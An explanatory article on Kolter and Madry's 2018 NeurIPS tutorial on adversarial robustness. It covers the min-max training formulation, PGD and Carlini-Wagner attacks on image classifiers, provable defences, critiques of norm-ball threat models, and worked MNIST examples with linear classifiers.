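# The min-max view of adversarial robustness in Kolter and Madry's 2018 NeurIPS tutorial

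## The tutorial and the ideas it builds on

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Ordinary image classifiers mostly lack it. An attacker can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In December 2018, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Aleksander Mądry (often spelled Madry) of MIT taught a two-hour tutorial on adversarial robustness at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine-learning conferences, and published accompanying notes with runnable code online. They treated attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem, in which the trainer chooses the model that minimises the largest loss an attacker can cause.

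The phenomenon was about five years old by then, at least in image networks. In the tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter credit two 2013 papers, one by Christian Szegedy and colleagues and one by Battista Biggio and colleagues. They also point to work on fooling classifiers that goes back to 2004, well before deep networks took over image recognition.

### Classifiers, losses and norms

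A classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters and written together as θ. Its input is a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and its output is one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier did on an example whose true class y is known. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes have a much higher loss than hesitant ones.

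Training means looking for the θ that makes the average loss over a set of labelled examples small, and gradient descent is the standard way to look. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Each update moves θ a short step the other way,

θ := θ − α · (gradient of the loss with respect to θ),

where α is the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too long, so practitioners use a small random batch, often a hundred or so examples, and call the method stochastic gradient descent. The same calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, with θ held fixed. An attacker who follows that slope upwards finds a bad image by much the same procedure that the trainer used to find a good θ.

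The networks in the tutorial consist of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). For example, a unit with weights 1 and −2 and constant 0.5 turns the inputs (0.5, 0.2) into 0.6. For the inputs (0.1, 0.8), z is −1, so the unit returns 0. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear; without them, any stack of layers would reduce to one linear function. A moderately large network has an enormous number of linear pieces, which causes most of the difficulty in proving anything about such networks.

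A norm measures the size of a change to an image. For example, in an image with two pixels, each valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a perturbation might be δ = (0.03, −0.04). Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, ignoring sign, which is 0.04. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. For two pixels, this ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

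The difference between the two norms grows with the size of the image. In a picture of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can make many tiny changes that add up. Kolter and Mądry mainly use ℓ∞ limits. In his slides, Mądry called the choice of permitted perturbations an important question but set it aside, saying only that a defence must at least handle small norm-bounded changes.

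Papers in this literature often use two collections of labelled images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, of which 10,000 are reserved for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, frogs and lorries. Nearly all the experiments in the tutorial's notes use MNIST, which is by far the easier of the two, because a small network learns it in minutes.

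### Robust optimisation before deep learning

The idea of planning for the worst case is much older than the study of adversarial examples. In robust optimisation, somebody has to choose a decision x before learning the value of some uncertain quantity u, and knows only that u lies in a given uncertainty set U. The robust choice is the x whose worst outcome over U is least bad:

minimise over x the maximum over u in U of f(x, u),

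where f is the cost. Kolter, teaching the subject in 2018, dated the field to a paper that Allen Soyster published in 1973. Its standard textbook is *Robust Optimization* (2009), by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski.

For example, suppose u lies somewhere between 1 and 3 and the loss is the distance |x − u|. The robust choice is x = 2, since the loss then never exceeds 1. But this choice can do worse on average. If u equals 1 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, choosing x = 1 gives an average loss of 0.2 and a worst case of 2, while the robust choice gives a loss of 1 every time. Whether the robust choice is better depends on who picks u. If u is random, the average loss is usually what matters, but an opponent who can see x will pick the u that makes the loss largest.

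For some problems the inner maximum has an exact formula, and the min-max problem shrinks to an ordinary minimisation. Course slides from the University of Waterloo, which cite the 2009 textbook alongside the work of Mądry's group, set one such case as an exercise. In linear regression one looks for weights w that make the length of Xw − y small, where each column of the table X is one measured feature. Now let an opponent shift every column by a vector of length at most λ. The worst he can do with column j is to push the error further in the direction it already points, which adds λ|wⱼ|. Over all columns the damage comes to λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the robust problem is

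minimise over w: ‖Xw − y‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ denotes that sum. Statisticians already knew this formula as the square-root lasso, a method for keeping regression weights small. A penalty that looks like a matter of taste turns out to be exactly the insurance one needs against a particular opponent.

Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss is a complicated function of the pixels, and its maximum inside an ℓ∞ ball is hard to find. To apply robust optimisation to them, researchers have to replace the exact inner maximum with something they can compute. Mądry's group used a lower bound on the maximum, while Kolter's group used an upper bound.

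### Training against strong attacks, and training with proofs

Both groups started from the complaint that attacks kept breaking new defences. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk at Stanford, Mądry described the field as an "arms race" in which each proposed defence fell to a slightly retuned attack. One of his examples was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Kolter (2018) opened *15-780 Graduate Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture in a Carnegie Mellon course that spring, with the same example and a more recent one. Attacks on nine of the defences accepted at a leading conference that year had been published before the review period ended. He concluded that "the attackers are winning".

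Mądry presented 2017 work with Aleksandar Makelov, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu. They responded to the arms race by fixing in advance which changes an attacker may make to an input and writing down the worst-case loss over all of them. An attack is then a method for estimating the inner maximum. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made against its current parameters, is a method for solving the whole min-max problem. Mądry credited two 2015 papers, by Huang and colleagues and by Shaham and colleagues, with similar formulations. His group's contribution lay less in the formula than in the claim that a good enough attack makes the approach work in practice.

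They settled on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps, returns to the permitted set after each one, and is run from several random starting points. Nothing guarantees that PGD reaches the true maximum of the loss. Mądry argued from experiments that the highest peak it found was probably close to that maximum, because different starting points led to many different peaks of similar height. He acknowledged that his group had checked its attacks only against other gradient-based methods, and that much higher peaks might exist where such methods cannot easily reach them. The group publicly challenged others to break its MNIST model.

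Kolter was not satisfied with that kind of evidence. In the 15-780 lecture he classed the work of Mądry's group among heuristic defences, which he said keep getting broken, and he added that nobody knew if or when the right one would be found. The alternative was formal verification, which searches exhaustively for a successful attack and either finds one or proves that none exists. The search is combinatorial, however, which limited the method to small networks. Kolter and his student Eric Wong had been working on a method between the two.

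Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, began with the set of all outputs that a ReLU network can produce as the input ranges over a small ball. Optimising over that set is hard because it is not convex, meaning that its shape can have dents. They enclosed it in a larger convex region, over which optimisation is easy. If even the worst point in the larger region gets the right label, then so does every perturbed input in the ball. A misclassified point in the region does not prove that a real perturbation can fool the network, since the point may lie outside the true set. Finding the worst point is a linear program, but solving one for every image at every training step would be far too slow. In the version presented at a conference the next summer under the same title, Wong and Kolter (2018) explained that a related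 problem, the dual, gives a valid bound without being solved exactly and can itself be written as a deep network. The bound can then serve as a training loss.

The provable guarantee covers only the training images, whose true labels are known. For a new image, Kolter proposed checking whether the prediction provably stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around the image received. If it does, no attacker with that limit can have changed the answer, because the untampered original also lies inside the ball. The check catches every successful attack of the permitted size, but it also flags some images that nobody has tampered with.

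One group replaced the inner maximum with the highest loss a search could find, which may be too low, and the other replaced it with an upper bound, which may be too high. A model can therefore look safe because the attack was weak, or unsafe because the bound was loose. The true maximum lies between the two values, which is a good reason to teach the two approaches together.

### The event and the notes

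NeurIPS scheduled the tutorial for Monday 3 December 2018, in Room 220 CD of the conference centre in Montréal. It was in the first session of the day, from 8:30 to 10:30 a.m. (NeurIPS, 2018). People elsewhere could also watch, because the organisers streamed the conference live from that day on (Facebook, 2018). In their abstract, the speakers promised to emphasise verification and formal guarantees, and to treat robustness as more than a security question.

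Kolter and Mądry divided the tutorial into four parts. Packt Hub (2018) reported the next day that Mądry opened with the ways deployed machine learning fails. He covered altered test images, poisoned training data and attackers who steal a model by querying it, and then introduced the optimisation view. Kolter took the two middle parts, the first on adversarial examples and verification and the second on training robust models. Gu's (2021) course slides, *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness*, follow the same plan and divide the verification material into attacks by local search, exact proofs by combinatorial search, and proofs by convex relaxation. Mądry closed with "Adversarial robustness beyond security", on how robust models differ from ordinary ones in how much data they need, how accurate they are and what they learn.

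The written notes have four chapters: an introduction, linear models, the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. The last two closely match Kolter's two parts. Readers can download the notes as Jupyter notebooks, which combine explanation, code and printed results, and can edit and rerun the code. The code uses PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. In the fourth chapter, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the code includes copies of the functions it needs from the third, downloads MNIST automatically and prints its error rates after every pass over the data, so readers can compare their own run with the published one line by line.

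On the last slide, Mądry and Kolter labelled the notes "work in progress", and the fourth chapter is unfinished. Two of its sentences break off halfway, and its ending mentions a "next chapter" on the benefits that robust models already bring. That chapter seems never to have appeared. Almost two years later, Zhang (2020) retold the notes slide by slide in *Adversarial Robustness*, which has four sections and ends with adversarial training. A reader's undated list of links, *Adversarial Robustness Tutorial Link*, also runs from Chapter 1 to Chapter 4. The closest thing to a sequel is MadryLab's *AdvEx Tutorial*, a pair of notebooks on adversarial examples and "human-ML alignment", but it draws on papers from 2019 and belongs to a separate tutorial.

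## A pig classified as an airliner, and the min-max problem behind it

The first chapter of the notes begins with a photograph of a pig. The code runs the picture through ResNet50, a 50-layer network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When Zhang reran the code in 2020, the network's top label was "hog", with a probability of 0.9961 and therefore a cross-entropy loss of about 0.0039.

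An attacker wants to make that loss large without visibly changing the picture. In this example, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 2/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so the limit is a shift of two levels. ResNet50 expects rescaled colours, and the code rescales them inside the model so that the limit applies to the original pixels.

The attack is a short loop that starts with a perturbation δ of all zeros. Each pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and moves δ a small step in the direction that increases the loss. The code then clips any entry beyond ±2/255 back to that limit. *Introduction to adversarial robustness*, a reader's undated notes on the same chapter, gives the loss at every fifth step of a 30-step run. The probabilities below follow from those losses.

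| Steps taken | Loss | Probability of "hog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0039 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.0069 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.0158 | 0.984 |
| 15 | 0.0801 | 0.923 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 0.000007 |
| 25 | 14.0 | 0.0000009 |

The probability of the true class barely changes for fifteen steps, then collapses within five. The slow start comes from the cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability of the true class, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is −(1 − p), which is about −0.004 at the beginning. The attacker's steps are therefore tiny while the classifier is confident, and they grow as its confidence falls. By the end of this run, the classifier gave "wombat" a probability of 0.99992. Zhang's rerun also ended at "wombat", and he described the altered picture as extremely similar to the original pig.

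The attacker can also choose the wrong answer in advance. For this targeted attack, the notes maximise the loss on the true class minus the loss on the target class:

maximise over δ in Δ: ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − ℓ(h(x + δ), y_target),

where h gives the network's scores, ℓ is the loss and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. The cross-entropy loss of a class is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores, minus that class's own score. The logarithm is the same in both terms and cancels, so the attacker is simply maximising the target's score minus the true class's score. With "airliner" as the target and 100 steps, Zhang got a confident "airliner".

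The slides for the live tutorial show a similar pair of pictures, labeled "pig" at 91% and "airliner" at 99%. Mądry and Kolter stress that the added noise is not random. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from Mądry's MIT course, that random noise of the same size causes a misclassification only a small fraction of the time, whereas a step along the loss gradient very often causes one. The pig example uses one photograph and one network, so it proves that such perturbations exist but not how common they are.

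### From training to attack, and back

Training an ordinary classifier on m labelled images means solving

minimise over θ: (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and attacking it on a single image means solving

maximise over δ in Δ: ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y).

Training and attacking a network use the same loss and the same calculus, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it. Training adjusts θ without restriction while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and changes the image by a perturbation that must lie in Δ.

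The comparison also explains why ordinary training gives so little protection. The training objective is an average over images drawn from some source, with no adversary. In the lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues argue that nobody should be surprised when the resulting model fails against one. A network can correctly classify nearly every image drawn from that source and still misclassify an image very close to each one, because random sampling almost never produces those nearby images.

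Their remedy is to put the attacker inside the training objective. In the notation of the tutorial's first chapter, the full problem is

minimise over θ: (1/|D|) Σ_(x,y)∈D max_δ∈Δ(x) ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y).

Here D is the set of labelled training examples, |D| is its size, and h_θ(x) is the list of class scores the network computes from the image x. Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may add to x, such as an ℓ∞ ball. As before, y is the true class, θ the parameters, ℓ the loss and δ the perturbation.

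The maximum, which is the inner problem, is inside the sum, so the attacker picks a separate δ for each image. The outer problem is the search for θ. Solving it by gradient descent requires the gradient of the maximum, which Danskin's theorem gives under certain conditions.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the same formula with an average over all the images the model might be given. They valued it mainly because a small value is a guarantee against every permitted attack, including ones not yet invented. A misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average worst-case loss is 0.07, an attacker can fool the model on at most about 10% of the images, since 0.07/0.69 is roughly 0.1.

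The guarantee holds only if the trainer knows the true inner maximum, and an attack such as the pig loop may not reach it. The guarantee also covers only the images in the average. In the tutorial slides, Mądry shows that adversarially trained networks lose much more accuracy than ordinary networks when moving from training images to new ones, so a good result on D may not carry over to new images.

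### Whether every attack and defence fits the formula

In Zhang's retelling, the notes claim that every attack approximately solves the inner problem in this formula, and every defence approximately solves the outer one. In the 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues had said only that most earlier work fits the formula. The stronger claim is worth testing on cases that don't seem to fit.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a well-known attack in 2017 that turns the inner problem around. The pig attack fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the largest loss. Carlini and Wagner fix the outcome, a wrong label, and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. In practice they minimise a weighted sum,

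‖δ‖ + λ · F(x + δ),

where F measures how far the image still is from getting the label the attacker wants, and λ sets how much that matters compared with the size of δ.

The two kinds of attack are closely related. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier on some image has an ℓ∞ norm of 1.3/255. An attacker can then fool the classifier on that image with a limit of 2/255 but not with a limit of 1/255. Knowing the smallest successful perturbation therefore tells us whether an attack can succeed at any given ε. But it does not give the largest cross-entropy loss. The smallest successful change leaves the image barely over the boundary between two classes, where the loss may be around 0.7, while the pig attack reached 14. So Carlini and Wagner's attack solves the inner problem, as claimed, if cross-entropy is replaced with a loss that counts mistakes, as 1 for a wrong label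 and 0 for a right one.

The claim about "every attack" fails for some of the attacks that Mądry described at the start of the tutorial. An attacker who poisons the training data changes D, and one who steals a model by querying it may never cause a misclassification. The claim can only hold for attacks that alter an input to a trained model.

Defences that detect or reject suspicious inputs are harder to fit into the min-max formula, because it has no option for rejecting an input. This can be added by letting the network return "reject" as an extra class, with zero loss for rejecting an altered image and a positive loss for rejecting an untouched one. The attacker then needs a δ that produces the wrong label and evades the detector, and the trainer minimises the largest loss that such a δ can cause. Kolter's proposal to flag any image whose label might change somewhere in the surrounding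 ball is a detector of this kind, and it still works against an attacker who knows exactly how it operates.

For most detectors of that period, the designers instead ran existing attacks and trained the detector to recognise the results. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why this looked so promising. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a defender can learn to spot from samples. Once the attacker takes the detector into account, the distribution is no longer fixed. Carlini and Wagner broke many of the published detectors, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer statements of the rules might have avoided the episode. Such a detector is an approximate solution of the outer problem only in the sense that the output of any procedure that returns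 some θ is one, however badly that θ performs. The claim is therefore more useful as a standard for judging defences than as a description of what their designers were doing.

### Why the attacker moves second

The detector designers had, in effect, let the attacker move first. In the min-max formula the attacker moves second, choosing δ after seeing the finished model θ. The fourth chapter of the notes, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, assumes that the attacker knows θ completely and can tailor the attack to it. The chapter allows that one might want to assume a weaker opponent, such as one who cannot solve very large search problems, but says that the "power" of an adversary is hard to define. According to Mądry and Kolter, keeping θ secret does not give security, because attackers can construct adversarial examples from a model's answers alone.

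A small game shows how much the order can matter. Let θ and δ each be −1 or 1, and let the loss be θδ. The defender wants the signs to differ, and the attacker wants them to match.

If the defender moves first, the attacker copies the sign and the loss is 1 whatever θ the defender chose, so the minimum over θ of the maximum over δ is 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender takes the opposite sign, and the maximum over δ of the minimum over θ is −1. In any game of this kind, the min-max value is at least as large as the max-min value, and the gap between them is the advantage of moving second, which here decides the outcome. A defence tested only against attacks fixed in advance gets a score closer to the max-min value, which can greatly overstate its robustness.

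Mądry and colleagues called their formula a "saddle point problem", and many later writers copied the phrase. Strictly, a saddle point is a pair (θ*, δ*) at which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone:

L(θ*, δ) ≤ L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*) for every permitted θ and δ,

where L is the loss. If such a pair exists, the min-max and max-min values are equal and it does not matter who moves first. The little game has no such pair. At θ = 1, δ = 1, the defender would rather switch to −1. The attacker would then follow, the defender would switch back, and so on forever.

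The classical theorems that guarantee a saddle point require a loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in θ and concave (dome-shaped) in δ. A deep network's loss is generally neither, as Mądry's group acknowledged. Their method does not need a saddle point, because every θ has a worst-case loss and the trainer looks for the θ that makes it small. But without a saddle point, training on one fixed collection of adversarial examples may not be enough, since a model that handles all of them may have new weak spots. Adversarial training therefore generates new examples as θ changes.

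Randomizing can make the two values equal. Suppose the defender plays θ = 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, and the attacker knows q but not the outcome of the draw. The expected loss is (2q − 1)δ, so the attacker can make it |2q − 1|. Choosing q = ½ reduces this to 0, compared with 1 for the best fixed choice. By the same reasoning, an attacker who has to move first can raise the value from −1 to 0 by tossing a coin. These random strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. However, if the attacker sees the defender's draw before choosing δ, the loss is 1 again.

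In 2020, Pal and Vidal proved a result of this kind for classifiers with two classes. They showed that if the boundary between the classes is straight near the input, a one-step gradient attack and a defence based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, form a Nash equilibrium. The result gives conditions under which the arms race could stop, which the min-max formula alone does not. But the assumption is a strong one for a deep network, whose boundary can bend many times inside a small ball. An equilibrium also means only that neither side can improve alone, so the attacker may still succeed often.

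### Which changes an attacker may make

So far Δ has been a ball of small perturbations. Ideally, it would contain every change that leaves the image looking the same to a person, and an ℓ∞ ball is a stand-in for that set. Five months before the tutorial, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, argued that the ball was a poor stand-in and that research built on it had little to do with security.

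Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need a perturbation that people cannot detect, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate heavy cropping. A spammer creates an image from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble. The best-known example in the literature was a stop sign altered with subtle marks to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over.

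The norms also match human vision poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from the original can also look very different from one another.

Gilmer and colleagues backed this up with an experiment on the MNIST model from Mądry's group, which was then the best defence on that dataset and unbroken within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. They left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched and let the attack change the rest of the background without limit. A person can still read the digits easily, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder version, they drew a line at a random angle across the image and checked whether the model's label changed. This needed no access to the model's weights, and the median number of tries before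 an error was 6.

They also described what they called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with the rest on this point, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces a comparison from his work with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin in which one defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

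Mądry and Kolter did not really contest the objection. Their slide on permitted perturbations lists rotations, shifts, and changes that barely affect the features computed by another image network, and they invite the reader to add whatever else is needed. They set the question aside, but a simple argument supports their demand that every defence handle small norm-bounded changes. If a realistic set of perturbations contains the small ball of norm-bounded changes, its worst case is at least as bad as the ball's, so a model that fails on the ball also fails on the larger set.

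Robustness on the ball is therefore necessary for any guarantee over the larger set, but it may be worth little on its own. An attacker who can scribble on the background doesn't need tiny perturbations, and a defence that protects against them while adding ordinary errors may leave the system worse off. Gilmer and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument when the goal is to secure a particular product. However, they were criticising defences presented as security measures and explicitly exempted work with other motives, and Mądry and Kolter also wanted to know how and why networks fail.

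The formula accepts any Δ, so the dispute is about what people can compute. Keeping δ inside an ℓ∞ ball takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write down the set of all images that look the same to a person. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* calls that set "extremely hard to characterize". The chapter adds that a model trained against one kind of perturbation will do badly against a completely different kind, though extending the method to a few norms at once would be easy. Goodfellow and two colleagues took up norm balls in 2014 as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

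## Telling zeros from ones with a linear classifier whose worst case is exact

The second chapter of the notes replaces the deep network with a linear classifier, for which the inner maximum has an exact formula. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Its score is

h(x) = wᵀx + b,

where wᵀx is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the pixels. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other, so it is convenient to write the true class y as +1 or −1. The margin is the product y·h(x). It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss is

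L(margin) = log(1 + exp(−margin)),

which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes.

### The attacker's best move

This loss always falls as the margin grows. To make the loss as large as possible, the attacker therefore only has to make the margin as small as possible:

max over δ of L(y·(wᵀ(x + δ) + b)) = L(y·(wᵀx + b) + min over δ of y·wᵀδ).

The perturbation appears only in the last term, which is a sum of one product, y·wᵢ·δᵢ, per pixel. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can minimise each product without thinking about the others. If y·wᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Both cases fit in one formula,

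δ = −y·ε·sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Each pixel then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. All of them together lower it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The largest loss any permitted attack can cause is exactly

L(y·(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖₁).

For example, a classifier with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0 gives the three-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.1, 0) a score of 0.4 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3, which is correct because y = +1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker chooses δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the image becomes (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). The new score is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.05, so the predicted label flips. The formula gives the same score without constructing the attacked image, since ‖w‖₁ = 3.5 and 0.3 − 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.05. It also gives the smallest ε at which an attack can succeed, 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086.

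The third pixel in this example ends up at −0.1, below the value for black. If the attacker has to produce a valid image, that pixel must stay at 0 and the score falls only to 0, exactly on the boundary. The derivation ignores this restriction, and so does the code in Zhang's 2020 retelling of the notes. The formula is exact for the whole ℓ∞ ball but slightly overstates what an attacker can do with valid images.

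Kolter proved the same result in a few lines in the 15-780 lecture. His proof works for any loss that falls as the margin grows, not just logistic loss. The restriction to two classes does matter, because with ten classes the attacker has nine margins to reduce, one for each wrong answer, and the δ that reduces one the most usually isn't the best against another. You can still decide exactly whether an attack can succeed by checking the nine margins in turn, but the largest cross-entropy loss no longer has a simple formula.

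For a linear classifier, Kolter's test for suspicious inputs also simplifies to one comparison. If the score is further from zero than ε‖w‖₁, no perturbation of size ε can change the prediction.

### Other limits and the dual norm

The same argument works for any norm. If the attacker must keep ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the margin falls by ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖\* = max of wᵀδ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

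This is the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are duals of each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The results for the three-pixel example with ε = 0.1 are as follows.

| Limit on δ | The attacker's best move | Dual norm of w | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | change every pixel by 0.1 | 3.5 | −0.05 |
| ℓ2 (straight-line length) | change pixels in proportion to their weights | 2.29 | 0.07 |
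| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | spend everything on the pixel with the largest weight | 2 | 0.1 |

Only the ℓ∞ attacker succeeds, because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows a much larger total change than the other two limits.

The norms also explain why random noise is a weak attack. If each pixel changes by ε with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε‖w‖₂. An attacker who chooses the worst signs moves it by ε‖w‖₁. For a 784-pixel image with weights of equal size, that is 28 times as far.

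### Zeros and ones from MNIST

The notes test the formula on real images, using only the zeros and ones from MNIST. The test set has 2,115 images, 980 zeros and 1,135 ones. The classifier has one weight for each of the 784 pixels and one constant. In Zhang's version of the code, training takes ten passes over the data, and the attack then changes every pixel by 0.2. This change is visible and about 25 times the limit in the pig example. Zhang could tell the altered digits from the originals but did not think they would fool a person.

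The best δ depends on the label but not on the image, so the attack needs only two patterns, one for all the zeros and its negative for all the ones. Zhang plotted the pattern and saw something like an imperfect combination of a white 0 and a black 1.

An undated Chinese blog post, *Adversarial Robustness - Theory and Practice*, also reruns the chapter's code and reports that the error rate rose from 0.04% on unaltered images to about 85% under attack. This is worse than ignoring the image and always answering "one", which would be wrong on 46% of the test images. The attack can push the error rate past that level because it uses the true label.

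Zhang got a much smaller effect. His error rate rose from 0.02% to 18.72%, and he wrote that he could not reproduce the sharper drop in performance reported in the original tutorial.

Zhang's error rate of 0.0002 probably comes from dividing by the wrong number. He also reported that his classifier got two test images wrong, which is 0.0009 of the 2,115 zeros and ones but exactly 0.0002 of the 10,000 images in the full MNIST test set. His code divides the mistakes by the length of the dataset, and his plotting code has to use an index to pick the zeros and ones out of that dataset, which suggests that the other eight digits were still in it. The slides omit the data-loading code, so this remains an inference. His error rate after robust training, 0.0045, also fits this explanation, since it equals 45 mistakes out of 10,000 and no whole number of mistakes out of 2,115 gives either rate.

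With the right divisor, his figures come close to those in the blog post.

| Training | Test images | Blog post | Zhang, as stated | Zhang, out of 2,115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unaltered | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.09% (2 mistakes) |
| Ordinary | attacked | about 85% | 18.7% | 88.5% (1,872 mistakes) |
| Robust | attacked | at most 2.5% | 0.45% | 2.1% (45 mistakes) |
| Robust | unaltered | about 0.3% | 9 mistakes | 0.43% (9 mistakes) |

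So Zhang had probably reproduced the result after all, and his drop was if anything slightly sharper.

The robust classifier in the table comes from putting the exact worst case into the training objective:

minimise over w and b: (1/|D|) Σ L(y·(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖₁).

In the code, this means subtracting one term from the score. The training loop never has to run an attack, because the formula already contains the result of the best one. The objective is convex in w and b, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the best possible value. In the blog's experiment, training ran for 20 passes, and further passes did not help.

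The 2.5% in the blog post is both a measurement and a guarantee for those test images, because the formula gives the true maximum.

Robust training also lowered accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. Zhang's classifier made nine mistakes instead of two, and the blog's figures imply a rise from one mistake to six or seven. The counts are small, but they rose in both runs, and Zhang called this a fundamental trade-off.

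### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks familiar to statisticians, who often add a penalty on large weights to the training objective. Ordinary ℓ1 regularisation minimises

(average of L(margin)) + λ‖w‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In robust training, the ℓ1 norm sits inside the loss, where it lowers each margin before the loss is computed. This changes how hard it presses on the weights.

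With the penalty outside the loss, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ always raises the objective by λ times that increase. With the penalty inside, it raises each image's loss by about ε times the increase, multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class after the attack. That probability is 0.88 if the margin after the attack is −2, and below 0.01 if the margin is 5. Nearly all the pressure to keep ‖w‖₁ small therefore comes from images that the attacker can fool or nearly fool.

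If the classifier gets every training image right even under attack, multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every worst-case margin by ten and lowers the robust loss, so nothing in the objective stops the weights from growing. An ordinary penalty on the weights would stop them, but smaller weights are not necessarily safer. Halving the weights in the three-pixel example halves the penalty, but the margin under attack only changes from −0.05 to −0.025, so the label still flips. A large margin relative to ‖w‖₁ protects an image.

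Robust training also changes which pixels the classifier relies on. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 0.5 in ones and 0.3 in zeros. This difference helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker with a limit of 0.2 can darken the pixel in every image of a one and brighten it in every image of a zero. The averages then swap, and the pixel is evidence for the wrong class. Robust training tends to shrink the weight of such a pixel and keep pixels whose averages differ by more than 0.4, which the attacker cannot reverse. This also changes the perturbation pattern, which looked more like a zero in Zhang's plot after robust training than before.

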